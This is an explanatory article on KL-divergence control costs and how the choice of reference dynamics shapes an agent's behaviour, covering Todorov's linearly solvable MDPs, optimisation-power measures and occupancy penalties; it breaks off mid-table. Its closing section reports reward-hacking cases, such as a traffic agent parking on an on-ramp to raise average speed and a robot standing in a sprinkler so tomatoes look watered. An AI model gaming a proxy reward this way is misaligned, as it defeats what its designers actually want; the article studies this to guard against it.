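# Choosing the reference dynamics against which an agent's control is charged

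## How a control cost charges an agent for departing from a reference

A control cost is a penalty on an agent for behaving differently from some reference. The reference is a probability distribution over either what the agent might do next or what might happen next. The penalty is zero when the agent follows the reference, and the agent weighs it against whatever it gains by departing. Engineers use control costs to steer robots, cars and small aircraft, neuroscientists use them to model habit and mental effort, and AI developers use them to keep a language model in training near the model it started from. The mathematics is nearly the same in each field, but the reference differs, which changes the resulting behaviour.

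### States, policies and KL divergence

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. At each step, the world is in some *state* and the agent takes an *action*, which affects the next state. The agent also receives a *reward* or incurs a cost. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward or, by control engineers' convention, the lowest expected total cost.

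Finding that policy is hard because the best choice now depends on later choices. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) explains this with a maze, where the value of turning left now depends on which way the agent turns at the next junction, and that depends on the junction after it. The Bellman equation relates these choices by setting the expected cost of a state equal to the cost of being there plus the expected cost of wherever the best action leads. Finding the best action requires a search over actions at every state, which makes the equation nonlinear and, for large problems, slow to solve.

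To charge for departures one also needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With π for the agent's distribution and p for the reference, it is

KL(π||p) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / p(x) ).

The control cost is based on the ratio of each outcome's probability under the agent to its probability under the reference. It is the natural logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the outcomes the agent produces. The cost is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

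*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin toss in which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The coin is fair by default, and the agent can bias it for a control cost equal to the KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one. Forcing tails every time would cost ln 2, or 0.69, which is more than the expected cost of 0.50 for leaving the coin fair. The total expected cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the probability of heads is 0.27.

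KL divergence is not symmetric, and a control cost puts the agent first: KL(agent||reference). In this order, as *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the penalty falls on probability that the agent places where the reference has little. Suppose the reference takes an action 1% of the time and the agent takes it half the time. That costs 1.61 nats. If instead the reference takes the action half the time and the agent only 1% of the time, the cost is 0.64, and giving up the action altogether would raise it only to 0.69. Taking up something rare is expensive, then, while dropping something common is fairly cheap. (Doing something to which the reference gives no probability at all costs infinitely much.)

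The opposite order, KL(reference||agent), penalizes the agent for assigning low probability to what the reference does. Machine-learning papers call that order "forward" and the control cost, KL(agent||reference), "reverse" because, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes, the names follow the position of the distribution that stays fixed. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a different optimal policy for each order, and the exponential formula used in most of this subject holds only for KL(agent||reference).

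### Todorov's construction

Todorov built a class of MDPs around this cost in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). According to Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, Kappen had independently found the version for continuous space and time in 2005.

The construction starts from a system that moves between states at random with nobody controlling it. Write p(j|i) for the probability that it goes from state i to state j. These probabilities are the passive dynamics. An ordinary MDP would now give the agent a list of actions. Todorov's controller instead picks a number u(j) for every possible next state and rescales the passive probabilities directly:

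π(j|i) = p(j|i) exp(u(j)).

The rescaled probabilities must still sum to one, and a transition with zero passive probability stays at zero for any u. Within those limits, the controller can impose any dynamics. The control cost is KL(π||p). Since u(j) is the logarithm of π(j|i)/p(j|i), this cost equals the average of u(j) over the next states under π.

Todorov interprets the KL divergence as the price the controller expects to pay for a transition before it learns the next state. Before each transition, the controller promises a price u(j) for every possible next state j. If the system moves to state k, the controller pays u(k), or collects money if u(k) is negative. To make a state more likely than it would be under the passive dynamics, the controller has to promise a positive price for it.

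Now add a cost q(i) for being in state i, and let v(i) be the lowest total cost, state costs and control costs together, that the controller can expect from i onwards. The Bellman equation becomes

v(i) = q(i) + min over π of [ KL(π||p) + Σ π(j|i) v(j) ].

The minimum looks like another search, but it has an answer in closed form, and the supplementary notes to Todorov's 2009 paper give a short derivation. Since v(j) equals −ln exp(−v(j)), the two terms in the bracket merge into one average, that of ln[ π(j|i) / (p(j|i) exp(−v(j))) ]. This is almost a KL divergence between π and the product p·exp(−v), except that the product does not sum to one. Divide it by its sum, G(i) = Σ p(j|i) exp(−v(j)), and the bracket turns into −ln G(i) plus a true KL divergence. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal. So the best controlled dynamics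 are

π*(j|i) = p(j|i) exp(−v(j)) / G(i).

In this operation, called tilting, the controller multiplies each reference probability p(j|i) by exp(−v(j)), which is larger for better outcomes j, and renormalises. Costs and goals enter only through exp(−v(j)), which does not depend on the current state i.

One substitution remains. Put the optimum back into the Bellman equation and it reads v(i) = q(i) − ln G(i). Define z(i) = exp(−v(i)), which Todorov later called the desirability of a state, and exponentiate both sides:

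z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ p(j|i) z(j).

The equation no longer contains a minimum and is linear in the unknown z, so ordinary linear algebra solves the whole control problem. This is why the problem is called a *linearly solvable* MDP. Unrolling the equation step by step shows that z(i) is the average of exp(−total state cost) over runs of the passive system, a result that appears in lecture slides by Todorov (2014), *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*. One can therefore work out the optimal control by observing the uncontrolled system.

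On a map of the internet's routers with 190,914 nodes, Todorov used the linear equation to recover shortest path lengths about five times faster than with dynamic programming. He took a random walk on the map as the passive dynamics and set the cost of each step high enough (40 units) that the control cost had little effect. The linear equation also saves computation when goals change, because the part that describes movement between states comes entirely from the reference, so an agent can compute it once and reuse it. Piray and Daw propose that the brain stores this part, and *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an agent that has learned it, and knows how actions move it between states, can directly compute the best values for any new set of rewards at the end states. If the reference changes, the agent has to compute the stored part again.

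### A two-state example

In the smallest possible problem, the system is either away from a goal or at it. Each step away costs 1, and reaching the goal ends the run at no further cost. Let p be the passive chance of reaching the goal on any one step. At the goal, v is 0 and z is 1, so the linear equation for the "away" state is z = exp(−1)·[p + (1 − p)z], which gives z = p/(e − 1 + p).

| | Passive chance 0.5 | Passive chance 0.1 |
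|---|---|---|
| z | 0.225 | 0.055 |
| Expected cost v with optimal control | 1.49 | 2.90 |
| Expected cost with no control | 2 | 10 |
| Controlled chance of reaching the goal, per step | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Control cost per step, in nats | 0.22 | 0.94 |

The two columns differ only in the reference. The goal, the cost of delay and the rate charged for control are the same. With the less favourable reference, the agent's control cost per step is more than four times as high, yet the agent reaches the goal less reliably.

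The control charge depends on the outcome of each step. When the passive chance of reaching the goal is 0.5, the controller is charged 0.49 if the system reaches the goal and credited 1 if it does not. When the passive chance is 0.1, the charge rises to 1.90 and the credit is still 1. At the optimum, these amounts make the total cost of a run the same however many steps it takes. With a passive chance of 0.5, a run that succeeds at once costs 1 for the step plus 0.49, or 1.49. If the first step fails, the credit of 1 cancels the cost of that step and the system is back where it started, so the total is still 1.49.

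The agent that succeeds 67% of the time cares no less about the goal than the one that succeeds 82% of the time, but an observer who saw only their behaviour could easily think it does. Todorov's method for inferring an agent's costs from its observed transitions needs the passive dynamics as an input.

### The same formula for policies

In most of reinforcement learning the reference is a policy π₀ over actions, and the designer sets a penalty weight β, the amount of reward that one nat of departure costs. (Todorov's version has β equal to 1.) The agent maximises expected reward minus β times KL(π||π₀), added up over the run. The same algebra gives

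π*(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

where Q(s,a) is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the formula in full and names the references most in use: a uniform distribution over actions, and the pretrained model when the agent is a language model. If each action leads to one known next state, then choosing an action and choosing a next state amount to the same thing, and this formula and Todorov's coincide.

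If one action is worth 2 more than another, a β of 1 multiplies the reference odds between them by 7.4, while a β of 10 multiplies them by only 1.2. As β grows, the agent's behaviour returns to the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the reward determines nearly everything, but the reference still matters when several outcomes tie for the best reward. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that the limiting distribution divides probability among the tied outcomes in the same proportions as the reference.

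The Q in the formula has to include the control costs that the agent will incur later. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the ordinary Q, from the problem without a penalty, leaves them out and in general gives the wrong policy. In the two-state example, an agent with no control cost would go straight to the goal for a total of 1, so the ordinary calculation puts the cost of being away at 1 instead of 2.90. Tilting a passive chance of 0.1 with that figure gives a controlled chance of 0.23, when the correct answer is 0.67. Leaving out later control costs therefore makes the agent exert too little control now.

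Dymetman also proves that, for a single choice, any distribution's score falls short of the best achievable by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted reference. Liu gives the same result for runs of many steps. Maximising reward under a control cost is therefore the same task as imitating the tilted reference, which is a reweighted version of the original. So a designer who picks a reference is choosing the behaviour that will be reweighted as well as the baseline for the control cost.

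### Three readings of "passive"

The mathematics does not determine what the reference represents. For example, a driver might approach a bend that leads to their office on a day when they mean to go somewhere else. The reference could be the car's motion with nobody at the controls, which is straight on. It could also be what the driver does out of habit, which is to take the bend, or what an instructor in the passenger seat would do, which is to brake and look for the right turning. Braking adds to the control cost under the first two references but not under the third.

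The word "passive" comes from the physical reading, in which the reference is what the system does without control. Todorov defines the passive dynamics as behaviour "in the absence of controls", and Piray and Daw give the example of a rocket in a gravitational field, whose thrusters burn fuel to change its course. On this reading, the control cost can track energy. For a system with continuous motion and random noise, the KL divergence over a short time is the squared size of the control signal divided by twice the noise variance, multiplied by the length of time, and the squared control signal is the engineer's usual measure of energy. The match is loose, though. Dividing by the noise variance makes the control cost high for a system with little noise, however much energy its motors use, which Todorov lists among the limitations of the framework. And in discrete problems the passive dynamics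 are usually a random walk, which is not how a robot behaves with its motors off.

Psychologists and neuroscientists, by contrast, mostly take the reference to be what the agent would do without deliberating. Piray and Daw call it a default policy and use it to explain habits, slips of action, and why overriding them takes effort. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL divergence measures the information an agent needs to turn its general tendencies into a choice suited to the present state, and the model predicts slower reactions when this is high. On this reading the agent is charged for thinking, an idea from the theory of bounded rationality, and the reference describes the agent rather than its surroundings.

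The reference can also be what a trusted party would do. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) lists expert demonstrations, a safe prior and a stabilising controller as baselines worth staying close to. A designer imposes this charge because departures from the trusted behaviour seem risky, not because they use fuel or mental effort, and can set β higher the riskier they seem. One can test a physical reference by switching off the controls, and a habitual one by watching what the agent does under time pressure, but no such measurement can establish whether the trusted party deserved the trust. If its behaviour was poor in some situation, the control cost penalises the agent for doing better there.

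## How the reference sets the price of each intervention

Suppose an agent handling complaints for a shop can leave a complaint unanswered, send a standard reply or issue a refund. The designer could penalize it for departing from any of four references. The inaction reference leaves 97% of complaints unanswered and sends the standard reply to the rest. The second reference is a human clerk, who usually sends the standard reply. The third is a base model (a language model before reinforcement learning), which also tends to send the standard reply but issues refunds more often than the clerk. The fourth is a uniform reference, which gives all three options the same probability. If the agent picks one option with certainty, the control cost is −ln p, where p is the probability of that option under the reference.

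| Reference | Probability of silence, reply, refund | Cost of silence (nats) | Cost of reply | Cost of refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0.97, 0.03, 0 | 0.03 | 3.51 | infinite |
| Human clerk | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 2.30 | 0.16 | 3.00 |
| Base model | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Uniform | 1/3 each | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Silence has a control cost of 0.03 nats when the reference is inaction and 2.30 nats when it is the clerk, although the agent does the same thing in both cases. Under the clerk reference, ignoring a customer is a substantial intervention, with a cost not much lower than that of a refund. The standard reply has the lowest cost under both the clerk and base model references, but under inaction its cost is more than a hundred times that of silence, and the cost of a refund is infinite.

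Suppose the reward is 0 for silence, 1 for a reply and 2 for a refund, and the penalty weight β is 1. Tilting each reference by these rewards gives the agent's best behaviour under that reference.

| Reference | Silence | Reply | Refund | Average reward | Control cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Human clerk | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
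| Base model | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| Uniform | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.27 |

The reward is the same in every row, but the share of customers the agent refunds ranges from zero to two thirds. The last column doesn't reliably show how tightly a reference constrains the agent. With inaction as the reference, the agent's total charge is close to zero only because each departure is penalized so heavily that it makes hardly any.

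The agent's charge is also lower than the prices in the first table suggest, because the agent mixes its choices. The charge is a KL divergence, which equals the average of −ln p over those choices minus their entropy, a measure of how varied they are. With the clerk as reference, the average price is 0.616 nats and the entropy is 0.542 nats, so the charge is 0.074 nats. The entropy depends only on the agent's behaviour, so the reference affects the charge only through the prices −ln p.

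### A new reference is a new reward

It follows that a designer can swap one reference for another and make up the difference in the reward. Let p be one reference and p′ another. For any outcome, ln(π/p) = ln(π/p′) − ln(p/p′). Averaging over what the agent does and multiplying by −β gives

E[r] − β KL(π||p) = E[r + β ln(p/p′)] − β KL(π||p′).

The left side describes an agent with reward r and reference p. The right side describes an agent with reference p′ and reward r plus β ln(p/p′), a term that is positive for whatever p makes more likely than p′ does and negative for whatever p makes less likely. If p′ gives some probability to everything the agent might do, the two sides are equal for every behaviour π, not only the best one, so the two designs are equivalent.

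In the complaint example, replacing the base model with the clerk has the same effect as keeping the base model and changing the reward, subtracting 1.39 for a refund and 0.69 for silence and adding 0.35 for a reply. A refund goes from being worth 1 more than a reply to being worth 0.73 less. Choosing the clerk as the reference therefore penalizes refunds, which a designer might hesitate to do explicitly in the reward.

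*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) uses this equivalence to simplify the theory. The tutorial treats the reference as a prior over actions and assumes that it is uniform, because the reward can absorb any other prior without loss of generality. Although the two forms are mathematically equivalent, people tend to inspect the reward for mistaken preferences and may miss the same preferences in the reference.

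For language models, the reference can supply most of the reward signal. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the score for the answer arrives only at the end. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write out the resulting reward for each token under the usual training method. The last token receives the score plus β ln π₀, where π₀ is the reference's probability for that token. Each earlier token receives only β ln π₀, apart from an entropy bonus. In a 300-token answer, the immediate reward for 299 tokens therefore comes from the reference. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) splits the objective the same way for a complete answer.

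The penalty weight β determines how much the two kinds of reward count relative to each other. With the clerk as the reference, the agent prefers a refund to a reply only if β is below 0.35. With the base model as the reference, the threshold is 0.91, which is why replies narrowly lead in the table.

In any one step, the control cost cannot exceed −ln of the smallest nonzero probability in the reference, a bound that Todorov derived in 2006. This bound limits how well a reference can work as a safeguard. With the clerk as the reference, no action has a control cost above 3.00 nats, so if a faulty reward function assigned 10 to a refund instead of 2, the agent would issue refunds 99.8% of the time. Only a larger β or a smaller reference probability would restrain it.

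Adding a reward through the reference can be useful when the designer knows something that the data obscure. Gupta, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs*, consider an online shop choosing a search algorithm for each customer query. Past sales give only noisy estimates of which algorithm works best, but the shop may know from experience that one of them is usually better. The reference gives this algorithm a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. Gupta and colleagues show that the resulting control cost equals an entropy bonus plus a change to each action's reward. This change is a large penalty for any action that the reference makes rare.

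They tested the idea on a small simulated problem with ten states and two actions, one of which was always better. An agent without a reference, which estimated the transition probabilities from 100 samples per state, chose the worse action in some states. Performance improved as they lowered the reference probability of the worse action. The gain depended on the reference favouring the better action. By the identity above, a reference that favoured the worse action would have added a reward for choosing it.

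One can also infer a reward from behaviour. If an agent is optimal under a control cost, β ln(π/p) equals its reward plus a term that depends only on how the value of its state changes from one step to the next, and adding such a term never changes which policy is best. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) applies this result by training a policy to imitate demonstrations, then using the log-ratio of that policy to a reference as the reward for further training. The imitating policy is already optimal for this reward, so further training starts from the demonstrated behaviour and tries to improve on it. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to larger models and harder tasks, with a uniform reference. The imitating policy must match the reference wherever there are no demonstrations, because any difference there would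 act as an unintended reward.

An observer who assumes the wrong reference will infer the wrong values from an agent's choices. The complaint agent trained against the base model replies 49% of the time and refunds 45%. By comparing these rates with the base model's, an observer would correctly infer that a refund is worth 1 more than a reply. An observer who assumed a uniform reference would instead infer that a reply is worth 0.10 more than a refund, reversing the agent's preferences.

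### Working backwards from costs to a reference

Ordinary decision problems come with a list of actions and a cost for each, and no reference at all. Todorov wanted to solve them with his linear equation, which works only when the control cost is a KL divergence. His solution, the *embedding*, is to look for passive dynamics that reproduce the listed costs. Let p̃(j|i,a) be the probability that action a leads from state i to state j, and let ℓ(i,a) be its cost. The embedding needs a state cost q(i) and passive dynamics p(j|i) such that, for every action,

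q(i) + KL( p̃(·|i,a) || p(·|i) ) = ℓ(i,a).

The unknowns are q(i) and the logarithms of the passive probabilities. The supplement to Todorov's 2009 paper combines them into one unknown per next state, c(j) = q(i) − ln p(j|i). Because the probabilities p̃ sum to one, the condition becomes

Σ p̃(j|i,a) c(j) = ℓ(i,a) − Σ p̃(j|i,a) ln p̃(j|i,a).

This is one linear equation per action, which a computer solves easily. Setting q(i) = −ln Σ exp(−c(j)) ensures that the passive probabilities sum to one.

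When each action has a single certain outcome, c(j) is the cost of the action that leads to j, and the passive probabilities are proportional to exp(−cost), so more expensive actions are less probable. Suppose that in the shop's accounts silence costs 1, a reply 2 and a refund 4. The embedding then gives a state cost of 0.65 and passive probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If all the actions cost the same, the passive dynamics are typically uniform over the states within reach, as *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation* (2019) notes.

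Such passive dynamics need not describe what would happen without the agent. They also depend on the units of cost. Doubling every cost lowers the passive probability of a refund from 3.5% to 0.2%, although it leaves the best policy of the original problem unchanged.

One of Todorov's examples includes an explicit option to do nothing. A machine's condition runs from 1 to 100, where higher numbers mean more wear and a higher running cost. At each step, an unrepaired machine has a 90% chance of staying the same or worsening by up to eight points, and a 10% chance of improving. The owner can buy zero to nine units of repair at 0.1 each, and each unit shifts these chances one point towards better condition.

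The passive dynamics cannot be those of the unrepaired machine. Away from the ends of the scale, one unit of repair has a KL divergence of 0.195 nats from the unrepaired dynamics, almost double its listed price. Any passive dynamics that reproduce the listed prices must therefore differ from what happens when the owner does nothing, so doing nothing also has a control cost.

The embedding works well as a method of calculation. Todorov solved the embedded problem and replaced each optimal choice with the nearest action on the original list. The resulting policy had a cost 0.9% above the optimum, compared with 64% for acting at random, though he had no theoretical bound on the error. An exact embedding is usually possible only when there are no more actions than possible next states. When there are fewer actions, as in the repair problem, many passive dynamics fit the same costs, and in his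 2006 paper Todorov picked one by a standard numerical method. A list of costs may therefore be compatible with many references, with no basis for choosing one as the agent's true default.

### Bits of optimisation power

Some writers have tried to measure how strongly an agent steers the world towards what it wants, and their measures also need a default distribution. The best-known measure is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*. It ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The optimisation power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share. An agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, since a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good. Simple counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. More generally, Yudkowsky weights them by a prior,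 the probabilities they would have if nothing were optimising.

A complaint agent prefers a refund to a reply, and a reply to silence. A reply scores 5.06 bits if the default is inaction, but only 0.15 bits if the default is the clerk, because the clerk gives a reply or a refund 90% of the time.

Yudkowsky's measure gives the lowest control cost at which an agent could guarantee an outcome at least as good as a given standard. To reach that minimum, the agent rules out every outcome below the standard and leaves the rest in their original proportions. The control cost is then −ln of the remaining outcomes' total reference probability, which is Yudkowsky's figure when converted to bits.

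KL divergence and optimisation power differ when an agent does badly, because KL divergence penalises unusual behaviour whether or not it achieves anything. An agent that always stays silent has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats (3.32 bits) from the clerk, but its optimisation power is zero because every outcome is at least as good as silence.

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so a narrow improvement and a huge one can score the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later essay, looks for a version that reflects how much better one outcome is than another. One candidate, which measures every outcome against the worst, fails because adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening can push the score towards zero. Another, based on work by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities by exponentiating them. The difference in bits between two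 actions then equals the difference in their expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits. A control cost avoids this dependence on scale only because the designer has already fixed an exchange rate, β.

A commenter on the essay illustrates the role of the default with a robot that tidies a room. The commenter gives the room a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If the room belonged to someone who tidied it half the time, the same work would score 1 bit.

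Other commenters object to building a measure on such a number. One argues that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem". A sensible default would make getting a taco less likely in a desert than in Berkeley, because tacos are harder to get there. But constructing that default requires already knowing what makes some goals harder to reach than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. A related worry is that probabilities describe an observer's knowledge. An observer who understood the robot perfectly would not be surprised by the tidy room, and it seems odd if the robot's power shrinks as the observer learns more.

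The reply is that the measure is relative to a prior by design. The prior describes what one would expect without an optimiser, so learning how the robot works does not change the score, but learning more about the room without the robot does. For example, an observer who becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy gives the robot more bits. The commenter who gave the robot example adds that one can run an experiment instead of imagining worlds, recording what happens in a messy room with the robot and then in the same room without it.

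This answers the worry about the observer's knowledge better than it answers the complaint about the default. Whoever runs the experiment must still decide what "without the robot" means. The room might be empty, or its owner might be there and start tidying once it was clear that the robot would not. In his essay, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about how people judge AI. They tend to treat a solution that seems obvious to a human as probable by default, so they give a program little credit for finding it, however unlikely a random process would be to find it.

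A high score is also not enough by itself to infer an optimiser, because the inference requires a second distribution for what an optimiser would do. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out, if any optimiser in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against one, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this kind of relativity affects every measurement of agency. They say that whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They don't settle how to choose among these frames, but suggest predictive usefulness as one possible test. That test might help someone measuring an existing agent, but it cannot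 select the reference for a control cost, because the cost pulls the agent towards whatever reference the designer picks. With a large enough β, the clerk reference would predict the complaint agent's behaviour very well, but so would an inaction reference if the designer had chosen that instead.

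## Whether to compare actions, transitions or visited states

The complaint agent makes only one choice. Most agents act many times, and each action affects the situation in which they choose the next. Their designers have to decide what to compare with the reference: single actions, their immediate effects, whole runs, or the states in which the agent spends its time.

Suppose a controller operates a water tank for 1,000 minutes. Each minute it can open a drain valve, which then stays open. If the valve is shut, the reference has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it each minute, and the agent has a 30 in 10,000 chance. The reference opens the valve in about 10% of runs, and the agent in about 95%.

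To compare actions, the designer takes each state the agent reaches and asks how likely the agent and the reference are to open the valve there. To compare transitions, as Todorov does, the designer asks the same about the next state. The answers agree for the tank because each action has one known result. (If two buttons opened the same valve, only the action comparison would charge the agent for preferring one of them.) A trajectory is the complete record of a run, with every state and action in order. An occupancy measure leaves out the order and records only how often a policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state. For runs without a fixed end, the usual definition is

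μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

where 1{…} equals one when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and zero otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number just below one, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to one.

| What the designer compares | KL(agent‖reference), in nats |
|---|---|
| Actions, averaged over the 1,000 minutes | 0.0023 |
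| Actions, added up over the run | 2.32 |
| Whole trajectories | 2.32 |
| Whether the valve is open at the end | 2.04 |
| Share of the run with the valve open | 1.46 |

The behaviour is the same in every row, but the control cost varies by a factor of a thousand.

### How the costs are related

The second and third rows agree because of the chain rule for KL divergence. The probability of a trajectory under the agent is

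P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Under the reference it is the same product with π₀ in place of π. If both act in the same environment, dividing one product by the other cancels the starting probability and every transition probability. Only the ratios π/π₀ remain. Taking logarithms and averaging over the agent's runs gives

KL(trajectories) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ) ) ].

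The divergence between whole runs is therefore the expected sum of the action costs, evaluated in the states that the agent (not the reference) reaches. This holds however unpredictable the environment is. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proves the identity for conversations, where the other party's replies are part of the environment, so their probabilities cancel. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives it for systems with continuous motion.

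The divergence measured on part of a trajectory is never larger than the divergence measured on the whole trajectory. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why by splitting the KL divergence of the full trajectory into that of the visible part plus nonnegative terms. In the tank example, the final position of the valve accounts for 2.04 nats, and the remaining quarter of a nat comes from differences in when the valve opens. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) applies this to a model that fills in a text step by step, using the divergence between the paths as an upper bound on the divergence between the finished texts.

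The bound also applies to occupancy measures, because sampling the state and action at a random moment of a run records only part of the trajectory. The KL divergence between two occupancy measures therefore cannot exceed the sum of the action costs, though it can greatly exceed their average.

Tilting also works for occupancies. According to *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017), a KL penalty on state-action frequencies gives an optimum that reweights the reference's frequencies instead of its action probabilities. The penalty applies to reaching unusual states as well as to taking unusual actions in them.

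### Small steps over a long run

If the total penalty on an agent's actions is small, its outcomes must resemble the reference's. A small average penalty per step does not guarantee this, because an agent that stays very close to the reference at every step can still accumulate a large total penalty over many steps and end up somewhere quite different.

Pinsker's inequality makes the first claim precise. The probability of any event can differ between two distributions by at most the square root of half their KL divergence, so an agent with a total budget of 0.1 nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 22 percentage points. This bound limits absolute changes, so it is less reassuring for rare disasters. With the same budget, an agent could raise the chance of an event from one in a million to about 1.2%.

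A limit on the divergence at each step lets the total grow with the length of the run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider a language model that writes 4,096 tokens and diverges from another version of itself by up to 0.0001 nats at each token. The total can reach 0.41 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability of an outcome to change by up to 45 percentage points. Early differences can matter most because they affect everything that follows, so *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a cumulative limit over the text.

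Even when the total divergence from the reference is tightly bounded, an agent can act very differently from the reference in rare situations. Li and colleagues prove that no bound on the total implies a bound on the largest single departure, because one nat of divergence in a situation that arises with probability p adds only p nats to the total. If an agent meets a certain emergency once in a thousand runs, diverging from the reference by 5 nats there adds only 0.005 nats to the total.

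### Reward hacking and the states an agent visits

The choice of comparison matters in practice when the reward is faulty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study agents trained on a proxy, a reward that stands in for what the designer wants. They call a proxy acceptable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, which can be any reference policy, such as a model of human driving. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

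In their traffic simulation, for example, the true reward favours short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers. An agent trained only on speed learned to park on the on-ramp, which let the motorway traffic flow freely and left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely. The correlation broke down because human drivers almost never create that state.

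Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agent's true gain over the base policy. With r for the correlation, and with both gains measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, Σ μ(s,a)²/μ₀(s,a) − 1, where μ is the agent's measure and μ₀ is the base policy's. The bound holds only if the base policy has a nonzero probability of visiting every state-action pair that the agent visits.

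The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy then leaves the proxy's error, which has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ₀ to μ can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². This limits how much of the proxy gain can be error, and the rest must be r times the true gain. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, error can account for at most 0.6 standard deviations, so a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25.

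Chi-squared divergence penalizes behavior that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the agent takes an action in some state 100 times as often as the base policy does, the penalty each time it takes that action is ln 100, or about 4.6, under KL and 99 under χ².

No comparable guarantee exists for penalties on actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues' counterexample works much like the water tank. In a good state, the base policy has a small chance of moving to a bad state, and the hacking agent doubles that chance. With γ at 0.99, the chance rises from 1% to 2%, a KL divergence of 0.004 nats per step, and the good state's share of the time spent in the two states falls from a half to a third. However, the proof relies on averaging the penalty through a factor of 1 − γ, which makes the penalty for doubling the chance of leaving shrink towards zero as the horizon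 grows. A KL penalty summed over the run would not vanish in this way.

### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic simulation and four other settings. In the pandemic simulation, the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the glucose simulation, the agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small gridworld, a robot moves between squares on a grid to water tomatoes, and it can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the last setting, a language model is trained with a weak model of human preferences as the proxy.

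The experiments covered a range of weights for each penalty, with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (proxy only) | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
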